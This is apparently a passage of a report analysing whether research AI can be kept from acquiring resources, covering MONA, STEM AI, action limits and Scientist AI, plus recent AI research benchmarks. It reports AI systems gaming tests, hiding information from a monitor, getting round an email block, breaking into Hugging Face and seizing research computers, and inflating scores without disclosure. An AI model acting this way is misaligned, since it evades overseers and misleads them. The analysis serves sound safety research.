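Suppose the planner counts only the work it will finish in the next five days. Working gives it 100 units, while going after the machines gives it none because that takes six days, so it works. It makes the same choice every morning and never acquires anything. It also misses its deadline, with only 600 units done.

The same planner never rewrites its program, because the figures for the two projects are identical. Changing the horizon can't rule out one project without also ruling out the other. Over the next h days, working produces 20h units and either six-day project produces 60(h − 6), which is larger only if h is more than 9. A planner that looks eight days ahead will do neither project, and one that looks ten days ahead has reason to do either.

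A horizon limit selects projects by how soon they produce results, regardless of what they involve. If rewriting the program took three days, the five-day planner would do it, to produce 120 units instead of 100. If obtaining the machines took one day, it would do that too, to produce 240. This is a serious weakness, because some ways of gaining resources, such as the Hugging Face break-in, take only hours. A short horizon would do more to prevent slow acquisition, such as building a business or a reputation.

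Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to keep the benefits of long-term planning by having an overseer do the looking ahead. In ordinary reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards, an action gets credit for everything that follows from it. Under MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), an action gets credit only for its immediate reward and for the overseer's estimate of how useful it will be later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing how things turn out. At each step, the two methods train a model to maximise different quantities:

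$$\text{ordinary: }\; r_i+\gamma r_{i+1}+\gamma^2 r_{i+2}+\dots \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: }\; r^{I}_i+r^{A}_i$$

Here r is a reward, i is the step number, and γ is the discount rate. The superscript I marks the immediate reward, and the superscript A marks the overseer's approval. The method resembles the earlier suggestion that a person could rate each hour of a six-month project.

Suppose each step in the 30-day job is a day and each unit of finished work earns one point. A day of work earns 20 points. A day spent rewriting the program earns nothing immediately, but the overseer expects the faster program to add 840 units by the end of the month, so she awards 140 points for each of the six days the rewrite takes. She awards nothing for a day spent seeking machines, although the machines would add just as much. Over many such jobs, the planner learns to rewrite programs and not to acquire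 machines. Approval can therefore separate the two projects, which a short horizon alone could not do. But the distinction depends entirely on the overseer, and one who cared only about the deadline would approve both.

### What MONA did in experiments

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared MONA with ordinary training in three small settings. In one, a version of Google's Gemini wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned points for writing correct tests, whether or not they were thorough, and then for writing a program that passed them. With ordinary training, it learned to write trivially easy tests, such as tests that all had the same answer. The model trained with MONA earned fewer points, but its programs did better on separate, more thorough tests.

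In another setting, the model reviewed invented loan applications in which the applicant's nationality always predicted the right decision, but cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The model first had to rewrite each application without the nationality, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. The model then had to decide from the rewritten version alone. Under ordinary training, the model learned to pass the nationality on through its tone. It described the same finances more doubtfully for an English woman than for a Welsh one, and the monitor rarely detected this. With MONA, the model did about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

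In the remaining setting, a simple grid, an agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected the first box going in. Long-horizon agents learned to block the camera with one box so that they could score twice, and short-horizon agents did not. This setting is the closest of the three to resource acquisition, because the agent uses moves now to be able to do more later. But the model could not acquire money, computing power or accounts in any of the experiments, so they are only indirect evidence about resource acquisition.

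The protection can easily fail. In one variation, the researchers replaced the overseer's approval with the result of letting a frozen copy of the model finish each loan decision, and the trained model soon went back to hinting at nationality. An overseer therefore has to judge whether a step seems sensible without waiting to see whether it works, so she may reject brilliant ideas. AlphaGo's "Move 37" in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players, and an overseer would probably have refused to approve it. Because of this drawback, Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems, and present it as preparation for much stronger ones.

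MONA changes an agent's incentives without removing any of its knowledge. The paper's formal analysis shows that an agent under ordinary training has an incentive to control every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has an incentive only for the current step. A MONA agent may know how to set up a theft that would succeed next week, but training doesn't reward it for doing so. It can still earn reward by misleading the overseer about the current step. Other training, such as on internet text, could also have given it an inclination to take resources.

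MONA's protection also depends on the length of a step. If a step lasts a day, an agent can seize a server and use it within that step, and MONA offers no protection. The researchers advise keeping steps shorter than the time the agent would need to do unacceptable harm, which may be very little for a fast and capable agent.

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, discussed a stricter kind of short-sightedness, in which a model chooses each answer by a fixed standard, such as how closely the answer matches what a group of people would say, and not by its consequences. Hubinger wanted developers to verify this by inspecting the model itself. MONA makes the training signal short-sighted, which is easier, but a model trained this way could still work out long-term consequences to pursue its own goals.

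### The four-hour assistant

Barnett and Gillen (2024) argue in *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* that limiting a powerful research AI to short tasks can't make it safe. They imagine an assistant that does four hours' worth of human work almost instantly and then reports back. A researcher who works 12 hours a day and wants progress to be 30 times as fast needs 360 hours of work from it each day. That is 90 tasks, or one every eight minutes, so the researcher can't properly understand what the assistant is doing.

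They also see a dilemma about memory. If developers wipe the assistant's memory after each task, it spends the next four hours catching up, like a scientist joining the Manhattan Project with no background. If developers let it keep what it has learned, it can build skills and plans over a much longer period, so it is no longer limited to four hours.

The researcher has only eight minutes per task if the goal is a 30-fold speed-up. At three times the normal speed, the researcher would set nine tasks a day and have 80 minutes for each. The dilemma about memory also depends on equating memory with planning horizon. A night watchman can read the previous night's log without planning the following night's rounds. Similarly, a model trained with MONA could use old notes without being rewarded for the later effects of new ones.

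But notes can carry more than knowledge. Some of OpenAI's agents, for example, left keys in them for later agents. Anyone who relies on short tasks therefore has to control what passes from one task to the next, and a plan that develops gradually is harder to recognise in a file of notes than a key or password.

### Gaps in the planner's knowledge

The simplest way to stop the planner from obtaining machines is to delete that action from its file of actions. It then can't obtain them however far ahead it plans, but it can still rewrite its program, and nobody has to approve each step.

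Hubinger describes a version of this called STEM AI. Developers would train a model only on abstract technical problems and use transparency tools, which show something of what a model is computing, to check that it isn't reasoning about anything else. Such a model could design proteins without any understanding of the people who would use them. Hubinger thinks this would make it much less able to trick anyone. However, gaining power would probably still help the best possible solver of technical problems, so its safety would depend on it never reasoning about the world outside those problems.

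Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) make the fullest case for keeping knowledge of people out of a model, in *Thoughts on Human Models*. They imagine asking an AI to design a city's transport system. If the AI knows a great deal about people, its design may look good because it is good or because the AI knows what people find convincing. If the AI knows nothing about people, a design that looks good is much stronger evidence of a good design. They compare this to an exam, which measures knowledge better when students have studied the subject than when they have studied past papers. Knowledge of people would also help an AI hide its activities or manipulate its operators.

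The transport example also shows why this is difficult. A transport system serves people, so an AI that knows nothing about commuting or parents with pushchairs will design a bad one. Kumar and Garrabrant add that even abstract puzzles reveal something about whoever wrote them. An engineering textbook reveals much more, since it mentions budgets, suppliers and deadlines. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that an AI trained in a virtual world would be less likely to learn about people than one trained on human text and video. But that would mean giving up the material that provides most of the knowledge in today's general-purpose models.

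Hubinger points out that STEM AI also couldn't help with the important task of making other AI systems do what people want, because its safety comes from not thinking about people. It might therefore make powerful technology easier to build but no easier to control.

Even if developers could remove every trace of human psychology, some ways of obtaining machines would remain. Renting machines means dealing with their owners, but breaking into them may require only knowledge of software. A STEM AI that could write software would probably be poor at winning allies and selling things, but it might be very good at gaining access to machines and computing power. To prevent that as well, developers would have to leave out much of computer science, including knowledge the planner may need to make its program faster.

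The gaps in the AI's knowledge and skills may not last either. Barnett and Gillen argue that difficult research always requires new facts and skills, and that the AI will have to decide for itself what to learn. For example, the mathematicians and physicists of the Manhattan Project had to invent new methods of calculation. People could decide what the AI may learn, but they would have to understand its problem well enough to know what it lacks, which would slow it down. An AI that makes this decision itself can learn how to obtain machines as soon as it notices that it is short of them.

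A gap is an even weaker safeguard if it consists of a false belief. Barnett and Gillen describe an AI that solves puzzles and could cheat by tampering with the program that checks its answers. Training against cheating might give the AI a lasting aversion to it, or might only instill the false belief that tampering never works. Both would produce the same behaviour until the AI discovered that tampering can work. A planner whose file lists every attempt to get machines as hopeless would likewise be safe only until it discovered the error.

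Gillen has since restated the report's argument in terms of beliefs instead of goals, and now stresses that succeeding at some tasks requires true beliefs about the world. That version bears more directly on STEM AI, because it raises the question of which true beliefs a field of research requires. Pure mathematics probably requires very different ones from medicine.

### Limits on actions and authority

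Developers can also limit what the planner can do with its knowledge and foresight without reducing either. The technologist Eric Drexler proposed an approach of this kind in a 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*. He described replacing one general-purpose agent with a large collection of AI services, each of which does a bounded task such as translating a document or designing a component.

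Drexler (2026), in *The Resource Frame*, describes dividing work among AI systems and people, much as large organisations already divide it. Some AI systems draw up alternative plans, and others help people evaluate them. People choose a plan, further systems carry out its tasks, and others check the results. Plans are only information until somebody adopts them. The systems that act have limited authority and resources, but Drexler does not want to limit their capability, and says "the smarter the system, the better" applies to every role.

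In the 30-day job, the planning system would return a plan covering both the faster program and the extra machines. A manager would approve the program and reject the machines. The system doing the work would have an account on one machine and no money, so it couldn't obtain others even if it read the rejected part of the plan. This arrangement takes the manager's time and causes delays whenever the work departs from the plan. For example, if the rewrite needs more disk space on day four, the system has to stop and ask.

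Drexler has another reason to expect such systems to stay within their limits. The argument that most goals give an agent reason to acquire resources applies only to systems that act on final goals, and Drexler thinks training doesn't produce such systems by default. Evolution kept only animals that preserved themselves long enough to reproduce, whereas training adjusts a model to do tasks better and doesn't reward it for surviving or for gathering resources for its own use. Drexler compares AI systems to dairy cattle, which breeders have made more productive but less able to live in the wild. He grants that models can learn power-seeking from human writing and that some kinds of training can encourage it, but he regards these as specific faults that developers can correct.

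The incidents of 2026 partly support this view, since the agents seem mostly to have been trying to complete their assigned tests. But hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face to do so, which shows that a system can be dangerous without any drive to survive. If developers can't count on a system's good disposition, they have to enforce its limits, and both OpenAI and Anthropic failed to keep their agents off the internet.

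Limits are easiest to enforce when there are few ways to reach a given result. Farquhar and colleagues mention an AI that manages a data centre's workloads, which could act freely within a range of settings known to be safe. An agent with a browser is much harder to limit. Qwen 3.8 got round a block on its emails by sending invoices. A rule against renting machines would leave the planner free to borrow them, or to persuade a colleague to rent some.

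Hubinger considers a rule under which developers train an agent for one kind of problem and also train it to halt whenever its situation looks too different from those it has practised on. Developers wouldn't have to list forbidden actions. A planner that had only scheduled computations would stop on reaching a cloud company's sign-up page. But research also leads to unfamiliar situations. If the rule is strict enough to block every new way of obtaining machines, it may also stop the planner from trying a new kind of program.

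### Prediction without goals

Bengio and colleagues want to remove the system's goals altogether. Their proposed Scientist AI combines a world model, which generates theories that could explain the available data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. Both represent uncertainty, so each answer comes with a probability. The training objective doesn't depend on the effects of the answers, so training doesn't reward the system for giving an answer that would bring about a particular result.

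Suppose someone asks a Scientist AI about the version of the 30-day job in which attempts to get machines succeed 30% of the time. It would estimate the chance of finishing 1,200 units as zero for working alone, 30% for seeking machines, and, say, 80% for rewriting the program. It would have no preference among them. Bengio and colleagues argue that such a system could also design experiments by estimating how well each one would distinguish between competing theories. If they are right, active science may need less agency than it seems to.

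They propose using the system to help human scientists, to help build more intelligent AI safely, and as a guardrail for ordinary agents. As a guardrail, it would estimate the chance that a proposed action will cause harm and block the action if that chance is too high. They also expect the system to become more accurate and safer with more computing power, which would bring it closer to the single best solution to its training problem. The paper sets out a research plan and doesn't report a working system that achieves these aims.

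The usual objection, which Wentworth raised about plans for curing cancer, is that a plan can include acquiring resources even if the planner never acts on it. If nobody can make the program faster, the correct answer to "How could I finish this job in 30 days?" is to get more machines, and a well-informed system could tell the user whom to ask or which computers are easy to break into.

The user could even be a short program that queries the Scientist AI for how likely each available action is to finish the job, carries out the most promising one, and repeats the process the next day. The program and the predictor together make up a planner, and neither contains much that the 30-day planner lacked. Hubinger raises a related problem inside the system. A model probably has to search for the best action for some purpose to answer a question about it, so a purely descriptive world model would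 have to refuse such questions or answer them in some safe way.

To address parts of this problem, Bengio and colleagues suggest having a second copy of the system check each answer and withhold it if releasing it would break ethical rules. Developers could also have the system predict what would happen in a world where it didn't exist, so that it can't influence events through its forecasts. An election forecast, for example, then couldn't come true merely because voters had read it. This addresses the system's own influence, but a user could still follow its advice.

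A person who reads a plan can also delete the part about machines, which works well if the plan has two steps. In a plan with a thousand steps, an account opened on day three and a favour done on day nine might together gain control of something, though neither looks important. MONA handles this better because it gives the planner no reason to include such steps unless the overseer can see why they are useful. A predictor asked only for the plan most likely to work has no such filter, and most of the plans that score well may include such steps.

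### Does hard research stay within its field?

Barnett and Gillen's main objection applies to every attempt to confine a research AI's planning to one field. They argue that in research on the scale of curing cancer, people can describe the result they want but can't specify the steps or list the obstacles in advance. An AI that succeeds must therefore keep pursuing the result and work out a new approach whenever it gets stuck. They expect training to produce this ability because storing a solution to every possible obstacle would take far more computation than solving each one as it appears.

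One obstacle is a shortage of resources. Barnett and Gillen note that a project may run short of different resources at different times, including money, energy and other people's labour. Someone designing a fusion rocket has to deal with a steel producer, test the steel, and renegotiate or find another supplier if the steel isn't good enough. On this view, a system that can handle whatever goes wrong in engineering has already had to learn some commerce. The argument resembles Yudkowsky's comparison of red and blue cars, but it relies on what research projects involve rather than on how minds work.

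One reply is that developers could make engineering more like chess by scoring rocket designs in a simulator. Buying real steel would not improve the score, so training would not reward the AI for learning how. Considering a design's effects on the real world would only add complexity, and training tends to favour simpler methods when they work equally well.

This reply is strongest for mathematics, where a proof checker can verify whether an answer is right. Barnett and Gillen include the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in their examples of large-scale science. AI has since helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, apparently without trying to take over. So at least one kind of research that they expected to be dangerous seems possible without disaster, although the general-purpose models that do such work were never confined to mathematics.

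The reply is weaker for a rocket. No simulator contains everything that might go wrong with one, so somebody has to run real tests and correct the simulator. If the AI runs them, it has to act in the world, whereas if people do, it stays within its field but has to wait for the results. Developers can also leave parts of the world out of the simulator. A simulator for rocket engines needs to represent heat and pressure but not the steel producer's finances, and a person can negotiate with the producer. The more of the real world a simulator includes, the more a plan that works inside it resembles one that would work outside.

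Barnett and Gillen say that an AI made by current methods and capable of such research is unlikely to be safe, but they don't claim that confinement is impossible. They accept that AI systems can do simpler work, such as writing fairly simple code, without this danger. Their argument therefore supports the inseparability claim for the hardest research with today's methods, but not for every possible system.

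### Which limits reduce ability?

Giving each confined planner a fair test of its ability to obtain two machines would show what its restriction really changes.

| Restriction | Does the planner obtain machines? | Does it rewrite its program? | What the restriction changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-day horizon | No | No | Its reason |
| MONA | Only if the overseer approves | Only if the overseer approves | Its reason |
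| No knowledge of how to obtain machines | Not until it learns how | Yes | Its ability |
| Limits on actions and authority | Only by getting round the limits | Yes | Its opportunity |
| Predictions without goals | No, but it can explain how | No, but it can explain how | Its reason |

Limits on a system's actions no longer apply once the test begins, because the testers supply the tools and permission. A system without goals has no reason to refuse, so it can tell the testers how to get the machines. The planner with a five-day horizon needs only a new horizon setting.

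MONA's effect on a model's ability to acquire resources is less clear. A model that has learned a great deal elsewhere keeps that knowledge, so it could probably obtain the machines when told to. But if developers used MONA from the beginning and never approved any acquisition, the model would get no practice at it. It might then lack the skill as well as the motivation, particularly for slow projects such as winning a supplier's trust, but nobody has tested this.

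Of these restrictions, only a gap in knowledge directly makes a planner fail the test, so it is the most promising way to build a counterexample to the inseparability claim. The gap would have to remain after the planner had done some reading and practice. To keep the planner from acquiring computing power and access, it would also have to include skills that a good software engineer uses every day.

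The difference also matters if somebody steals the planner or its owners change their minds. They can lengthen its planning horizon, give it a bank account or put its predictions into a loop, perhaps in an afternoon. Supplying knowledge it has never had would take longer, though how much longer depends on how quickly it learns.

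## How much research and engineering could a confined planner do?

A confined planner is worth building only if it can do useful work with what people give it. That depends partly on how often the work requires something new from outside, such as a chip, a permit or a supplier. Epoch AI's taxonomy of AI research lists more than sixty tasks in six categories and rates how far current AI systems automate each one. This section needs only a much coarser list, which ranks five kinds of work by how much they involve dealing with the outside world.

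| Kind of work | What it needs | Could people supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Computing power, published mathematics, a proof checker | Yes, before the work starts |
| Analysis of existing data | The same, plus the data and permission to use it | Yes, unless the analysis shows that other data are needed |
| Computer experiments on a fixed budget | Computing power for trials, a way to score results | Yes, though the planner may have reason to want more |
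| Running a laboratory | Materials, equipment, staff, safety approval | Yes, but needs change with each result |
| Delivering an engineering project | Suppliers, contractors, permits, sometimes customers | Mostly, with frequent consultation |

Yudkowsky put proof, data analysis and active science in the same order, but he was ranking the thinking they require.

### Mathematical proof

TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems in October 2026. The model solved or made substantial progress on open problems in 372 cases, or about 9% of the total if each result concerns a different problem. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that almost all of these results came from a single agent answering a single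 prompt. An agent working this way doesn't need to buy anything or negotiate with anyone.

Some problems need far more computing power. In September, about 10,000 OpenAI agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the agents' proof that the equations of fluid flow allow a fluid's speed to grow without limit in a finite time, even when the fluid starts at rest and the force on it is smooth. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet.

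OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculates that the agents' 300 billion tokens across all the problems they tried would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. The Navier–Stokes problem accounted for 130 billion of those tokens, or about $6.5 million. By comparison, OpenAI estimates that the tokens for its ten results of August 2026 would have cost about $2,000 in total. A prover may therefore need a few hundred dollars or several million, but people can pay either amount without giving the prover a bank account.

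People also decided how to allocate the computing power. OpenAI's staff chose the problems after hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two of the Millennium problems. After nearly 100 agents solved a problem related to Navier–Stokes, about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours, the staff concluded that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising target. They moved agents to it from the other problems and shared each group's best ideas with the other groups.

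If a single planner had been responsible for the Navier–Stokes proof, it would have had good reason to seek the computing power that the other groups were using. Instead, the staff decided how to allocate that computing power, and the agents still finished in under four days. Human control over computing power evidently doesn't have to make research slow.

These results came from models with broad abilities, as did OpenAI's earlier solution to a geometry problem of Paul Erdős, which eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* attributes to a general-purpose model. The results show that a model can do such mathematics without acquiring anything, but not that a model unable to acquire resources could do it.

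### Existing data

A planner that analyses data needs the data and often permission to use it. A hospital might require a named researcher to sign for its patient records. She can sign once, remove the patients' names and give the planner the file, and the planner can then work for weeks without contacting anyone.

Problems arise when the file is the wrong one. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, expert reviewers criticised the agents running on Opus 4.8 for relying heavily on artificial or hand-picked examples. GPT-5.6 Sol, working on one of the same questions, found a suitable real-world dataset. All the agents had full web access, so the Opus agents lacked judgment about which data they needed. An agent that can't tell what data it is missing also won't know what to ask a person for.

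Good analysis can also reduce the need for other resources. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 AI experiments, given a description of each experiment and the results of earlier ones in the same project. The simplest prediction is that the next score will equal the last one. Models have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of that prediction and the best accuracy that random variation allows. A planner can skip experiments whose results it already knows, so better prediction lets it do more with the same machine.

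### Experiments on a fixed budget

The main part of TasteVal measures how well a model chooses experiments. Each researcher, human or AI, gets 40 hours on one H100, a chip widely used for AI, and has at most 120 hours to finish. The eight tasks include choosing data to train a language model and making a model resist hostile prompts. The researcher only describes the experiments, and a separate AI agent writes the code, runs it and reports back.

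Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and compared the models with the best human attempt. Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt (margin of error 1.15 to 4.37), so it would take about 17 hours on the chip to reach the score the best expert reached in 40. Its runs cost $282 on average, including the chip, compared with $9,123 for the experts' runs.

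Jaffe and Sherburn also made a rare measurement of how limiting a planner's actions affects its work. Opus 4.8 did the tasks under the usual restriction, where it could only describe experiments to the coding agent, and also without it, writing and running all the code itself. It was 0.84 times as efficient as the experts with the restriction and 0.80 times without it, a difference well within the margin of error. The restriction therefore seems to have done its research little harm, though it nearly doubled the spending on AI models, from $101 to $190 per run.

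People also supplied a clear score for the usual tasks, and this may have mattered more. With it, the researcher always knows whether an idea has helped. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the two models they tested became roughly half as efficient. Four tasks are too few to rule out chance, but the result is plausible. A confined planner may depend on people as much for a good definition of success as for its hardware.

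Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes a stricter form of confinement. In 153 runs, 18 models tried to train a small language model to a fixed standard in as few steps as possible. Each agent had eight powerful chips and no outside connection except to the AI model that powered it. The agents started from a method that needs 3,290 steps, and the human record is 2,600. Fable 5 reached 2,726, closing 82% of the gap, and GPT-5.6 Sol closed 36%.

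Another AI model checked every run hourly. The company stopped these checks after hundreds of reports recorded no cheating or escapes. The contrast with the break-in at Hugging Face is encouraging, since these agents were also under pressure to improve a score. But they could make honest progress on their task, whereas many of the exercises that led to the break-in had no known solution.

None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model sort 540 submissions by originality. Most of the better ones combined published techniques, some altered a technique, and none introduced a component missing from the literature. The human experts' submissions contained no such inventions either. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to get a new method working.

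### From spending to obtaining

Using computing power well is part of being a good researcher. It is less clear how much of this skill would carry over to getting more computing power.

In the 30-day job, greater efficiency can either remove or create a reason to acquire machines. An ordinary planner completes 20 units a day on one machine, or 600 in the month, so it needs the two extra machines for a 1,200-unit job. A planner that is 2.3 times as efficient completes 1,380 units on one machine and can finish that job without acquiring more. If the job is 3,000 units, the ordinary planner can't finish even with three machines, which would bring its total to only 1,440. The efficient planner would complete 3,312 units with three machines, so it has a reason to acquire the extra two.

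The wording of the goal also affects whether a planner has a use for more resources. Prime Intellect told its agents to use the fewest steps possible and never to stop. Fable 5 had closed 41% of the gap to the human record after a day, and it took nearly nine days to reach 82%. Extra machine time still helped, though each further day added less, and under those instructions no amount would have been enough. An agent told to reach 2,900 steps could have stopped when it got there. People who want a planner not to seek more than its budget can help by setting a target that the budget can meet.

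A researcher who knows what another 20 hours on a chip would achieve also knows what those hours are worth, which helps when buying or renting them. That knowledge doesn't help with finding a seller, passing an identity check or paying the bill, and neither TasteVal nor Prime Intellect's trial gave the models any practice at those tasks.

A planner that depends on people for resources will sometimes have to ask for what it needs, and a convincing request is a way of acquiring resources. This happened on a small scale in the study by Kirgis and colleagues. The agents reached their deadline and submitted drafts that their own reviews had rated as weak rejections, along with a list of what they would do with more time. The researchers wanted to see the best the agents could do, so they gave them another 24 hours.

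This wasn't manipulative, and a confined planner that never reported a shortage would be much less useful. But it means the planner still has some incentive to become good at acquiring resources, even if people do the acquiring. If training rewards a planner for results that depend on extra chips, it also rewards whatever wording persuades a manager to provide them. The manager could ask for each request in a fixed format, with the cost and expected improvement, then compare the forecast with what happened. If somebody kept these records, an agent that exaggerated would soon lose credibility.

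### When the goal is to discover something new

TasteVal sets the problem and scores the answer. Open-ended research includes more of the work, and models have done much worse at it.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI asked Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a training method. Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time (75 times the TasteVal allowance) and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their methods with a recent one by human researchers, which neither model had seen and in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

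On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's improvement. However, its method made training much slower. After Epoch AI adjusted for that and left out gains from outside the rules, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance at all. Newer models that had probably seen the human paper during training also failed to match the human method, so thinking of the idea was only part of the difficulty.

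Both models also inflated their scores by repeating nearly identical training runs and benefiting from the lucky ones. Their reasoning showed that they knew the repeats would have this effect, but Sol's write-up didn't mention them and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing. Somebody therefore has to check everything such a planner reports. Checking takes expert attention, another resource that people must supply, and it may be harder to increase than the supply of chips.

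More resources probably wouldn't have rescued these projects. The Opus agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues left more than half their money unspent. Reviewers objected mainly to the choice of experiments and the reasoning in their papers, and Kirgis and colleagues expect that more time would have produced longer papers with the same faults. Sol, however, used up its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours still available, and had reserved only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper. An agent in that position would have had a reason to look for more money.

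People had to provide little during those six-day projects. They set up the repository and credentials, fixed a fault in the harness, extended the deadline and asked for a clearer draft. The two agents also had a paid credit for an outside reviewing service, which only one of them used. One agent saved an access token in its project files, where anyone with a copy of the files could have found it, so ordinary carelessness can evidently breach confinement.

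This could change quickly. On TasteVal, the efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November update from METR (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. Neither Epoch AI's experiment nor the one by Kirgis and colleagues included Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

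Better judgment would make a confined planner more useful, but also make resources more valuable to it. Once an agent reliably turns chip time into discoveries, its budget becomes the main limit on what it can do. The planners that are best at research will therefore probably have the strongest reason to acquire resources.

### Laboratories and building sites

Physical experiments involve many more dealings with the outside world. Suppose an AI is looking for a better battery electrolyte, the liquid that carries charge inside the cell. It chooses which mixtures to test, but the laboratory needs solvents, testing equipment, technicians and a safety officer's approval. People can arrange all of these, and they have to arrange some of them anyway, because an AI can't sign a safety form or employ a technician.

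Leaving purchases to people may delay research less than it seems, because the delay can be proportionally smallest in work that needs the most from outside. Suppose a round of battery experiments takes 17 days, including three for deliveries and two weeks for charging and discharging the cells. If a manager takes a day to approve the order, the round becomes about 6% longer. The same wait would make an hour-long computer experiment take 25 times as long.

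If a faster planner can suggest ten promising mixtures a day, the laboratory will quickly have more ideas than it can test. A second set of testing equipment would then help far more than better suggestions, and a planner whose goal is a better final battery would have a reason to seek the extra equipment. The laboratory's managers would still decide whether to buy it, and they may prefer to have the planner rank its ideas more carefully.

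Surprises are harder to handle. If the cells start to swell, the planner may need a different separator, the thin sheet that keeps the two sides of a battery apart. It has to know that such a product exists, and it should know roughly what it costs so that it doesn't design a battery around a sheet nobody can afford. It doesn't need to know how to bargain, so a laboratory planner can leave buying to people. But it would do badly if developers removed all its knowledge of what is for sale. For this kind of work, limiting the planner's actions is more practical than removing much of its knowledge.

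Engineering projects vary even more. Kirgis and colleagues note that an agent running on Opus 4.6 built and released an iPhone app in one of their earlier experiments, and MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) confirms that the app reached Apple's App Store. An app needs a developer account in the name of a person or an organisation, which people can open beforehand. Releasing the app is then mostly technical work. Attracting users is a different problem, which GPT-5.6 Sol faced when it took over an app with 61 users. How well a confined planner can "deliver a project" depends on whether the project ends with a working product or a profitable one.

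A footbridge involves more people. If the steel contractor falls three weeks behind, somebody has to decide whether to wait, pay for overtime or hire another firm. The right choice depends on the design, because a replacement firm may be unable to weld a difficult joint. It also depends on the contract and on whether the contractor can be trusted to catch up. A confined planner could work out how each option would affect the bridge, and a project manager could deal with the contractor.

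Many engineers already spend their careers on calculations and drawings while purchasing staff negotiate with suppliers. The two groups have to talk constantly, which takes time and causes mistakes, but bridges still get built. Barnett and Gillen are right that a large project needs somebody who can find another steel producer, but it doesn't follow that the same mind has to design the rocket.

### What the delay costs

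Competition gives companies a reason to reject this arrangement. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* points out that the first company to automate AI research could gain a decisive advantage, which is a major incentive to take people out of the process. A company that waits for a manager to approve each purchase might lose to one whose AI buys what it needs.

The TasteVal trend allows a rough estimate of what is at stake. If efficiency doubles every three months, a 10% improvement takes

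$$3\times\log_2 1.1\approx 0.41\ \text{months},$$

or about 12 days. A company whose research takes 10% longer because people handle its resources would therefore work at the speed of a rival using AI that is 12 days older. If human approval doubled the length of every project, the handicap would be three months. These figures assume that a trend from clean, well-scored tasks applies to a company's real work, which may be too optimistic about the pace of progress.

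The handicap could also accumulate. Suppose each company's progress comes entirely from its own AI's research. After a year, a company that is 10% slower will be more than a month behind, and the gap will keep growing. In a close race, some companies would not accept that.

The slowdown depends on how people grant resources. A one-day approval at the start of a 30-day project adds about 3%, while ten one-day approvals spread through it add a third. Companies can save time by granting a larger budget at the beginning, as TasteVal and Prime Intellect did, but the planner then controls more without further consent. A planner with several projects could also work on another while it waits, so an approval would delay one result without leaving the machines idle.

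Letting an AI get its own resources can also waste time. In July, OpenAI had to stop an evaluation after agents took control of some of its research computers, and someone then had to find out what the agents had done. Companies that count only the hours managers spend on approvals will overestimate how much time they would save by dropping the approvals.

The pressure to let a planner acquire its own resources is greatest in AI research, where a single experiment may take an hour and a lead of a few weeks can be valuable. A battery laboratory that already waits two weeks for its results has much less to gain from letting the planner buy supplies without going through the purchasing department.
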